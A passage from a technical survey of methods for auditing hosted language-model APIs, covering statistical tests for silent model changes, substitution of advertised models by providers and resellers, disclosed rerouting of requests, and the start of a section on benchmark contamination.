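If nothing has changed, the real split is one of many possible splits, and its S should not be unusual among them. With three responses per period there are only 20 ways to split them, and swapping the two groups gives the same S, so the p-value cannot go below 0.1. With ten per period there are 184,756 splits, so the p-value can go much lower.

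The test doesn't assume any particular shape for the fluctuations, but it does assume that the responses are interchangeable when the model has not changed. That assumption can fail if one period is busy and the other quiet, because traffic affects the arithmetic. Comparing whole days reduces the problem.

### TinyChange

To measure how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it for 1 to 512 steps, removing a share of its weights, or adding random noise to them. Some of the fine-tuning uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They applied TinyChange to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, producing 290 variants.

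Logprob tracking was compared with two alternatives: rerunning 100 algebra questions from the MMLU exam, and the model equality test, which compares samples of longer text. AUC here is the probability that a changed model produces a larger test statistic than an unchanged one.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Tokens per test, input and output | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
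| 100 MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Model equality test | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap a lot, so the AUC advantage over the algebra questions is uncertain, but the cost advantage is more than a thousandfold. The yearly costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices and, judging by the token counts, cover one response per prompt each hour. A test with ten responses on each side would therefore use 20 hours of data.

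The difference in sensitivity was clearest when the researchers removed weights. Logprob tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 with about one weight in a thousand removed, while the algebra questions needed one in 16 and the model equality test needed one in two. Logprob tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning was hard for all three methods to detect because it changes the weights so little. In one small model, 256 LoRA steps moved the weights about as far as a single ordinary step.

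The AUC is also a poor guide to how often an hourly monitor would raise false alarms. Run hourly, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. A practical monitor needs a much stricter threshold, which makes it less sensitive.

### Monitoring 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. They compared each day's 24 responses with the next day's and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

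| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years observed | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks AI | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Although these models' weights are public and fixed, the company hosting them can still change the precision, the software or the prompt format. The share partly reflects which endpoints were in the sample, but the rate of suspected changes also differed between providers. xAI, OpenAI and Azure together had 3 in 11.3 endpoint-years, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5, about four times the rate.

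The monitor detected no changes in OpenAI's endpoints, but this is limited evidence that they were stable. If changes occur at random, finding none in 6.9 endpoint-years is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.43 per endpoint per year, which is above the 0.4 observed for xAI. The detection threshold was also high. At an S of 1.0, token probabilities have shifted by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the live monitor would have missed many of the small changes that the laboratory test was designed to find.

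Chauvin and colleagues had no ground truth for any of the 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Two of the 37 were probably duplicates, because they appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model.

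### Detecting changes from near-ties

Logprob tracking does not work on the leading hosted models, which no longer return logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) introduces Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that needs only output tokens. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie as the most probable first token of the response.

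At a temperature near zero, an ordinary prompt gives the same first token every time, even after a small change in the weights. A border input gives sometimes one token and sometimes another, because the two are tied for most likely. A small change in the weights breaks the tie, and the endpoint then returns the same token every time.

The mathematics is simplest with two competing tokens whose logits differ by Δ. The probability of the leading token is

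$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

If a small change in the weights moves the gap by d, the squared signal-to-noise ratio per sample is

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{T^2}$$

The signal term, d²/T², grows as the temperature falls because the same change in the logits has a bigger effect on the probabilities. In a tie, p stays at 0.5 and p(1 − p) at 0.25, so the ratio grows without limit. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, faster than 1/T² grows, so the ratio falls to zero. The table gives the ratio for d = 1.

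| Temperature | Tie (Δ = 0) | Gap of 1 (Δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.0045 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |

For small changes, the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to this ratio. At T = 1, increasing the logit gap between two tied tokens to 0.1 raises one token's probability from 50% to only 52.5%, and detecting this reliably would take about 6,300 samples before the change and another 6,300 after. At T = 0.01, the same shift raises the probability to 99.995%, and a few samples are enough.

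Exact ties between real numbers should almost never happen, but Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues find many apparent ties, which they attribute to rounding and server nondeterminism. The batch effects that make repeated evaluations noisy therefore help detect changes, because they switch the order of two nearly tied tokens from one request to the next. A fully deterministic server would produce few border inputs, but its users could detect a change by checking whether any answer differed from before.

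To find border inputs, B3IT sends very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that return more than one first token. If two first tokens are equally likely, three requests return both with a probability of 3/4. A fourth request per prompt would be worthwhile only if more than three quarters of all prompts were border inputs. B3IT then sends each of five border inputs 50 times to record a reference distribution.

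A later check sends each of the five prompts three times. The simplest rule reports a change if a token appears in one set of samples and not in the other. With three samples this is too sensitive, because an unchanged even tie gives the same token three times in a row 25% of the time. In the experiments, the researchers instead used the total variation distance, averaged over the prompts:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_i|P_i-Q_i|$$

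If a prompt's reference distribution is 50–50, three identical tokens give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. If all five prompts have 50–50 reference distributions and the model has not changed, the chance that every prompt gives three identical tokens is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. With hourly checks, this would still happen roughly nine times a year, so the monitor has to wait for the result to persist before reporting a change.

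On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for a complete check every hour. The next-best black-box method, the model equality test at temperature 0, reached 0.88 and cost $67. B3IT's AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87. Logprob tracking performed slightly better than B3IT overall. Its cost was given as $0.14, but this is not directly comparable with B3IT's $2.20, because ten fresh logprob samples every hour would cost about $1.40.

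### B3IT on live endpoints

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints serving 78 models from 34 providers. With up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one on 76% of the endpoints without using a reasoning budget, and at least five on 69%. They included only endpoints that cost $0.50 or less per million tokens on average.

When a reasoning model would not answer without reasoning, they gave it a small reasoning budget and used the first word of its reasoning as the signal. This added only three endpoints, bringing the total to 78% of endpoints. It failed on two endpoints at Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, because those endpoints hid the reasoning. Many leading models also hide their reasoning or return only a summary, so this approach would not work on them.

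The number of border inputs found also depends on how a model is served. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier search found 50 after 4,720 requests to Anthropic's own endpoint, but none after nearly 15,000 requests to Amazon Bedrock. A preview version of Gemini 3 Flash yielded none after 15,000 requests on either of Google's platforms.

All the monitoring used temperature 0, and the study gives no separate result for endpoints without a temperature setting. The formula suggests that B3IT would lose most of its advantage on those endpoints. If the provider fixes the temperature at 1, a prompt with tied answers is hardly more sensitive than any other prompt with two likely answers.

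An evaluator can still compare ordinary sampled outputs, but this costs more. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) tests Stability Monitor, a tool that fingerprints an endpoint's behaviour every hour. On a model that the researchers hosted and altered themselves, it detected almost every change at the next fingerprint, but it took 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) notes that default temperatures may change over time on real endpoints. Logprob tracking would miss a temperature change, because logprobs describe the model at T = 1 whatever temperature the provider uses for sampling.

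Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this criterion.

One of the eight has a confirmed explanation. According to its public changelog, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters, on 29 January 2026. A customer who did not read the changelog would have kept measuring the new model under the old name. Two more of the eight involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to a newer version on 23 January, and the researchers suggest that the other two hosts may have done something similar, but this is only a guess because the companies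 are separate.

### What a short probe misses

Both methods detect a difference in the first token without identifying its cause. A new GPU, a quantised model, an edited system prompt and a different model can all trigger the same alert. The size of the signal also doesn't show how much a change matters to users. One of the 37 suspected changes, on an endpoint run by Chutes, altered the text of the returned tokens but not their probabilities, which probably means a superficial change to the tokenizer. A one-line instruction to keep answers short could do more harm while producing a smaller signal.

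Because B3IT is so sensitive, it may also flag harmless maintenance. An evaluator can run a full benchmark when a cheap monitor detects a change. The evaluator must already have benchmark scores from before the change, because they can't test the old version afterward.

A hosted model can change without the monitor detecting it. A provider could shorten answers by raising the probability of the end-of-response token, and the first token might stay the same. It could also change a safety filter that reacts only to certain topics. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when Anthropic's classifiers flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5, the company's own apps passed it to the weaker Opus 4.8. If Anthropic changed the classifiers' threshold, benchmark scores on the screened topics could change while the response to "x" stayed the same. Faults that affect only a fraction of requests are also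 easy to miss. If 16% of requests show a shift of 2 in the average logprob, S rises by only about 0.3, well below the live study's threshold of 1.0.

Providers can also block short probes. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring an output limit of at least 16 tokens for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, but not through OpenAI's own API. Chauvin and colleagues report no reason for the change, and there is no evidence that OpenAI meant to stop monitoring. If the model used all 16 tokens, the yearly cost of logprob tracking would rise from $0.14 to about $1.70, which is still cheap. A much higher minimum or a fixed charge per request would be a bigger obstacle.

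A provider that wanted to hide changes could look for the probes, and a customer who sends the letter "x" every hour is easy to spot. The provider could then route those requests to an old copy of the model or replay stored logprobs. With B3IT, replaying a single stored token would look like a broken tie and raise an alarm, so the provider would have to imitate the original mix of answers.

The evaluator can make probes harder to recognise by sending longer and more varied prompts from several accounts. In the logprob experiments, 33-token prompts worked about as well as single-letter prompts, so the main drawback is price. Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider that answered probes differently from other prompts would risk creating inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would hurt its reputation more than an undisclosed update would. These risks may deter a provider, but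 an outsider still cannot confirm that the same model answers the probes and everyone else's prompts.

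## Testing which model an endpoint serves

To test whether an endpoint serves the advertised model, an evaluator needs responses from a reference model and a statistical test of whether the endpoint and the reference model behave alike. Monitoring for changes cannot show whether the endpoint ever served the advertised model, because it only compares the endpoint with its own past.

Let P(y|x) be the probability that the reference model gives response y to prompt x, and let Q(y|x) be the same probability for the endpoint. The hypotheses are

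$$H_0:\;P(y\mid x)=Q(y\mid x)\ \text{for all tested } x,\,y\qquad\qquad H_1:\;P(y\mid x)\neq Q(y\mid x)\ \text{for some } x,\,y$$

If the test rejects H₀, the evaluator can conclude that the endpoint and the reference differ, with a known risk of a false alarm. If the test does not reject H₀, the evaluator has only failed to find a difference with those prompts and that number of samples.

For an open-weight model, an evaluator can compare the endpoint with a downloaded checkpoint, which they can sample without limit and whose logits they can read. For a closed model, the only reference is the provider's own endpoint. An evaluator can compare a reseller's endpoint with it, but has no reference for testing the provider's endpoint itself.

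### Model equality testing

Long responses rarely repeat word for word, so in a small sample it is no use counting how often each one occurs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure how similar the responses are instead. If two sources have the same distribution, a response from one should resemble responses from the other as much as it resembles responses from its own source. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) expresses this as a number:

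$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_P')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y_Q,y_Q')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_Q)]$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each source, and the last is the average similarity between them. The function k, called a kernel, measures the similarity of two responses to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a simple kernel based on Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two responses have the same token:

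$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y_i'\}$$

Suppose the prompt asks for three words about the sky. The reference returns "clear and blue" and "clear and bright", and the endpoint returns "grey and blue" and "grey and cold". Within each source, the two responses match in two positions. Between the sources, one pair matches in two positions and three pairs match in one, for an average of 1.25. The estimated MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.25 = 1.5.

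A permutation test, like the one in logprob tracking, shows whether 1.5 is unusually large. There are only two other ways to split the four responses into pairs, and they give estimates of 0 and −1.5. (The estimate can be negative because it leaves out comparisons of a response with itself.) The real grouping gives the largest of the three values, so the p-value is 1/3, and the evaluator needs more samples.

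With this kernel, the MMD equals the sum of squared differences between the two sources' token frequencies at each position:

$$\mathrm{MMD}=\sum_{i}\sum_{v}\bigl(P_i(v)-Q_i(v)\bigr)^2$$

Here P_i(v) is how often token v appears at position i. Because the MMD compares only these frequencies, it can be zero for two different models. For example, if one model answers "red apple" or "green pear" with equal probability and the other answers "red pear" or "green apple" with equal probability, each word appears equally often at each position in both models. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because kernels that can detect any difference need far more samples.

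The evaluation covered five open-weight models, which had to continue sets of 25 Wikipedia extracts for 50 tokens. The altered versions were quantised or watermarked. With ten responses per prompt from each source and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median power to detect an altered version was 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

Endpoints usually return text instead of tokens, so an outsider has to compare characters, which makes the test less sensitive. The table shows the test's power at ten responses per prompt when the reference is Llama 3.1 8B.

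| What the endpoint actually runs | Power |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, OLMo 7B or Llama 3 70B | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B (the previous version) | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (the larger model) | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a watermark | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B at 8 bits | 7% |

The 8-bit result is barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. A customer could use this test to catch a provider that swaps in another company's model, but usually not one that serves a 16-bit model at 8-bit precision.

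### The audit of 31 Llama endpoints

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies, each serving one of four Llama models. Because 16-bit weights are a normal way to serve a model, they compared each endpoint with both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version and rejected it only if it differed from both. They lowered the false-alarm rate to 1%, repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint if at least half of the repeats rejected it. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

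Eleven endpoints failed on at least one type of prompt: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon Bedrock's four, two of Groq's, and one each at Fireworks AI and Replicate. Every endpoint at Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed, as did the one tested at Anyscale. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that the team shared nothing with the audited companies before publication.

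An endpoint can fail the test even if it serves the right model. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its sample responses look like Llama's with less variety. For example, several runs gave the same publisher and year for the same book. Sampling at a lower temperature than requested could cause this. Endpoints that fail also don't always give worse answers. On programming problems, the MMD between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies.

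### The rank-based uniformity test

Model equality testing sends each prompt many times, and a provider could notice the repetition and send those requests to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues avoid this in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) by sending each prompt to the endpoint only once. Their prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, so each request looks like ordinary traffic. The evaluator runs the reference model on their own computer and samples 100 answers to every prompt there.

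The test scores each response by how unusual its tokens are. At every position, the reference model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least probable, and the score s is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the response. The evaluator then finds where the endpoint's score s_i falls among the m local scores s_ij for the same prompt:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{s_{ij}<s_i\}+U_i\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{s_{ij}=s_i\}\right)$$

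U_i is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint's response scores higher than 93 of the 100 local ones and ties with none, r is 0.93. An endpoint that runs the reference model should produce values of r spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model that picks less likely tokens would produce too many high values. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread, with the n values sorted from lowest to highest:

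$$\omega^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(r_{(i)}-\frac{i-0.5}{n}\Bigr)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

With four prompts, evenly spread values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give 0.02, while 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that send some share of requests to a quantised copy, and averaged the tests' statistical power over all shares from 0 to 100%. Each test used 100 requests to the endpoint.

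| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B at 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |

Neither test is much use for detecting 8-bit copies. The rank-based test was much better at detecting a hidden system prompt, added by the simulated provider, that encourages harmful answers, with an average power of 0.86 to 0.90.

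The two tests gave mostly the same results on live endpoints. Both flagged Llama 3.2 3B at the hosting companies Nebius and Novita in at least 94% of trials. But the MMD test flagged Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in 19%. The results differed because each response was missing a space at the start, which shifted every later character by one position, so hardly any characters matched. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the MMD test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

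Even if the prompts look ordinary, a provider that knew the method could evade it by sending the substitute model only prompts on which the substitute's answers would look typical. Zhu and colleagues have not tested the method against such a provider. The rank-based test also works only for open-weight models, because it needs the reference model's token ranks.

### Quantised and mixed models

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) examines how a provider could evade such tests. The provider could serve a quantised copy, substitute another model for a random share of requests, or recognise benchmark questions and answer only those with the genuine model.

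Several simple methods fail to detect quantisation. A program trained to recognise a model by its writing style was right about 50% of the time when distinguishing a model from its quantised copy, no better than guessing. Asking the model for its name also fails, since a quantised copy gives the same name as the original. Cai and colleagues also compared greedy outputs, but the texts never matched exactly. Exact matching is useless as a test because batching and hardware can alter the text even when the endpoint serves the right model.

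Random substitution weakens the MMD test for a mathematical reason. If a share ρ of requests goes to a substitute with distribution Q′, the endpoint's distribution is (1 − ρ)P + ρQ′. Its token frequencies then differ from the reference by only ρ times the full difference, and the MMD squares that:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,\,(1-\rho)P+\rho Q')=\rho^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q')$$

If a provider sends 10% of requests to a different model, the signal is one hundredth as strong as if it had replaced the model completely. The random error in the estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples, so detecting the 10% mixture takes about 100 times as many samples as detecting a full replacement. A dishonest provider can therefore save a little money on every customer with little risk of being caught, unless the evaluator has a test that looks for a few odd responses instead of a change in the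 average.

### Allowing for honest differences

API-TAIL, which came out in October 2026, tests which model an endpoint serves. It also deals with differences in how honest companies serve the same model, which older tests mostly leave aside. Companies choose different temperatures and truncation rules, add default system prompts, and apply penalties that discourage repetition, and they seldom document any of this. A test with a single reference can mistake these choices for a different model.

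Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore widen the null hypothesis. An endpoint counts as honest if at least one configuration in a set C of legitimate ones could have produced its responses:

$$H_0:\;Q=P_c\ \text{ for some } c\in C$$

Gao and colleagues accepted both 16-bit and 32-bit weights. API-TAIL has a larger set of 16 to 19 configurations that differ in temperature, truncation, system prompt, precision and penalties.

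The test scores each response by how surprising it is under the claimed model, which the evaluator runs locally. A token's surprisal s_t is its negative logprob at temperature T. H_t is the surprisal the model would produce on average at that position, and σ_t² is the variance. The score for the whole response is

$$z(T)=\frac{\sum_t\bigl(s_t(T)-H_t(T)\bigr)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

In the three-token example from the start, the one-word response "Melbourne" has a surprisal of 4.14 at T = 1. The average is 0.44 and the standard deviation 0.80, so z is 4.6. At T = 2 the same response has a z of only 2.4. The answer is therefore suspicious from an endpoint that samples at temperature 1 but not from one that samples at temperature 2, and the evaluator may not know which temperature the provider uses. API-TAIL estimates it from the responses:

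1. Send 200 different prompts, once each, and calculate z for every response at 151 temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80.
2. Choose the temperature at which the z scores add up to as near zero as possible. This absorbs most changes that affect all responses alike.
3. Count the responses whose z is still above 3.
4. Flag the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold. To set it, generate honest responses locally under every configuration in C, find the 95th percentile of the count for each, and take the largest.

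The thresholds were 5 to 8 responses in 200. If a provider substitutes another model 10% of the time, about 20 of the 200 responses come from the substitute, and the test detects this if enough of those are unusual for the claimed model.

Mei and colleagues tried this on two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, at 26 endpoints that they classed as honest. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 0.069. To measure power, they mixed real responses from cheaper models with responses they had generated from the claimed one. The table shows the main substitute for each model. For Qwen, it was the previous release, served by a third-party host. For Gemma, it was a Gemma model that uses only some of its weights for each token.

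| Claimed model and response length | Highest false-alarm rate | Power at 5% substitution | At 10% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, up to 30 tokens | 0.035 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, up to 400 tokens | 0.002 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, up to 30 tokens | 0.003 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma, up to 400 tokens | 0.069 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 10% substitution, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and response length. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

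One substitute, the previous release Qwen3.6-27B, was almost undetectable when it was served from its developer's own platform and wrote long responses. Power never exceeded 0.07, even with 400 requests and 25% substitution. The same model was detectable when served from the third-party host, so detection depends on how the substitute is served as well as on which model it is.

With thresholds set to cover the same range of honest configurations, the MMD and rank-based tests had zero power against 10% substitution. This comparison used short responses and adapted versions of both tests, with only two responses per prompt from each source for the MMD test. In a separate check on the Qwen model with ten responses per prompt, closer to the original design, the MMD test still had zero power at substitution rates of up to 25%. Neither test was designed for a null hypothesis this wide. Their published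 power figures still hold for an evaluator who knows exactly how an honest endpoint would be configured, but outsiders rarely know that.

Mei and colleagues, who developed API-TAIL, work at a company, TokenRhythm Technologies, and ran the comparison with rival methods themselves. They fixed the thresholds and comparisons before scoring any API responses, which limits how far they could have tuned the result. A bigger uncertainty is whether the "honest" endpoints were honest, because the team classified them from the providers' metadata and documentation and a short check that the temperature setting worked. If one of the 26 "honest" endpoints was substituting another model on a small scale, the study would have counted that endpoint's low flag rate as a success.

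The auditor also has to decide which configurations count as legitimate. When Mei and colleagues left out repetition penalties, the false-alarm rate at the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 0.269. They did include a default system prompt, but an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt still failed 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones. Endpoints with 4-bit weights nearly always passed on short responses, which a customer who paid for full precision may not consider correct.

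Like the rank-based test, API-TAIL needs the weights. Even an endpoint that returned the top 20 logprobs for supplied text would be a poor substitute, because the telltale tokens are often too improbable to be in the top 20. With only those logprobs, power on the long Qwen responses fell from 0.69 to 0.08.

### Closed models and fingerprints

Outsiders cannot compute token ranks or surprisal for GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The MMD test needs only samples, so an evaluator can still use it to compare a reseller's endpoint with the official one. Collecting both sets of responses at the same time keeps the evaluator from mistaking a model update for a substitution.

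*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests relays, which are services that pass requests on to other companies' models. The method builds a reference fingerprint from the official endpoint and checks whether the relay is consistent with it. It also tries to identify the model that answered and estimate what share of requests went to it. The benchmark covers 16 models from 10 families. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) introduces IRIS, a method that prompts models to generate random strings. Models are bad at this, and each has its own biases, so short outputs reveal a lot about which model wrote them. IRIS first estimates how much information each response from an endpoint carries, then uses that to calculate how many requests the audit needs.

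A two-sample test can show that an endpoint differs from the reference but can't identify the model behind it. A fingerprinting tool compares responses with a database of known models and reports the closest match. LLMmap, a widely used example, sends a fixed set of carefully chosen prompts and measures the distance between the responses and each model's entry. If the true model is missing from the database, the closest match will be wrong. Fingerprints are also meant to survive fine-tuning and changes in deployment, which makes them unsuitable for detecting quantisation.

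### The shadow-API audit

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present the largest collection of evidence about resold closed models. They studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where the responses come from, often to customers in countries where the official API is unavailable. In the published code of papers from two 2024 conferences, they found 92 projects that called a language model's API, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the addresses of these shadow APIs and eventually found 17 services used in 187 academic papers, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed venues. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

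Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models at each of three popular services, 24 endpoints in all. LLMmap matched 11 of them (45.83%) to a different model from the one advertised. It matched another three to the right model, but at an unusually large distance. At one service, GPT-4o mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. At two services, DeepSeek's reasoning model looked like its non-reasoning one.

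To check their tools, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints, three serving the claimed model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap was right 96% of the time, with a 3% false-alarm rate. The MMD test was right 88% of the time and missed 19% of substitutions. At LLMmap's false-alarm rate, 24 endpoints serving the claimed models would produce fewer than one false match on average, so chance alone can't explain the 11 found. But the check covered only three claimed models, and some of the matches look odd. One service's GPT-5 mini matched the full GPT-5, which costs more, so a cheating reseller would have no reason to make that swap. At two services GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, yet accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems was only 2 to 8 points below that of the official GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can perform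 about as well on standard tasks. It seems at least as likely that LLMmap detected something unusual about these endpoints and misidentified the model.

On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API but about 37% through each of the three services, even though its fingerprint was correct at all three. Zhang and colleagues suspect the services run the real model with its reasoning turned off or cut short to save money. The three scores were nearly identical, which could mean the services buy from the same supplier, but performance data alone cannot establish the cause.

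The paper separates three claims. Differences in accuracy, safety scores, response times or MMD results show *divergence*, meaning that the endpoint does not reproduce the official one. A fingerprint that matches a specific other model is *evidence consistent with substitution*, but not proof, because fingerprinting is probabilistic. A *deceptive model claim* occurs when an operator sells access under one model's name but the fingerprint matches another model. This does not establish that the operator intended to deceive, since its own supplier may have misled it.

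The endpoint results come from three services tested between September and December 2025 and do not extend to the other 14. They still matter for interpreting the 187 papers. In one test of attacks meant to elicit harmful answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through the official API and 0.67 to 0.68 through the three services, so a safety researcher who used one of them would have concluded that Google's model was safer than it was.

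### Variants and rerouting under one name

Evaluators can be wrong about which version of a model they tested even when the provider uses the model's real name. In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The model on the leaderboard was an unreleased "experimental" version tuned for conversation. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked about 32nd, so the earlier score was a poor guide to the weights developers had downloaded.

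Anthropic discloses that it reroutes some requests sent to Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported on launch day, 9 June, that higher-risk requests would go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's launch post lists the topics as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Anthropic promises to tell users each time a request is rerouted, and says this affects under 5% of sessions.

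Even if the average replacement rate is 5%, another model may answer every request on one topic. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because the classifiers pass those requests to Opus 4.8. Someone who ran such a test in the app would have measured Opus 4.8. By October 2026, the fallback for biology and chemistry had changed to Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The same biology test could therefore give a different score even if Fable 5 had not changed.

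According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, fallback is optional on the API, and the response's `model` field names the model that answered. After one fallback, later turns in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, without the usual marker at the point of the switch. An evaluator who turns on fallback should therefore record the `model` field of every response, not just look for refusals.

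That works only for rerouting that the provider chooses to reveal. Fable 5's safeguards on frontier language model development were invisible at launch, according to a post from Anthropic's developer account quoted by frb1 in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Anthropic explained that users can probe visible safeguards, so these take longer to make robust, while invisible ones can target requests more narrowly. WinBuzzer (2026) describes the hidden measure as protection against distillation and reports that it altered responses without telling users. Researchers objected that it could distort evaluations, and within days of the launch Anthropic apologised and announced that requests triggering it would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 too.

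## Testing whether a benchmark was in the training data

Even when an endpoint serves the advertised model, a high score may reflect memorization instead of ability. Contamination means the model's training data included the test questions, their answers or close variants of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the benchmark's software problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly request. The model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, the software it was repairing.

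OpenAI could read that reasoning, but outsiders usually can't. They also can't see the training data, or the token probabilities that might show whether a model was trained on a text.

### Min-K% Prob

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, start from the idea that unfamiliar text usually contains a few words the model finds very improbable, while text from the training data contains fewer. Their method, Min-K% Prob, takes the k% of tokens with the lowest logprobs and averages them:

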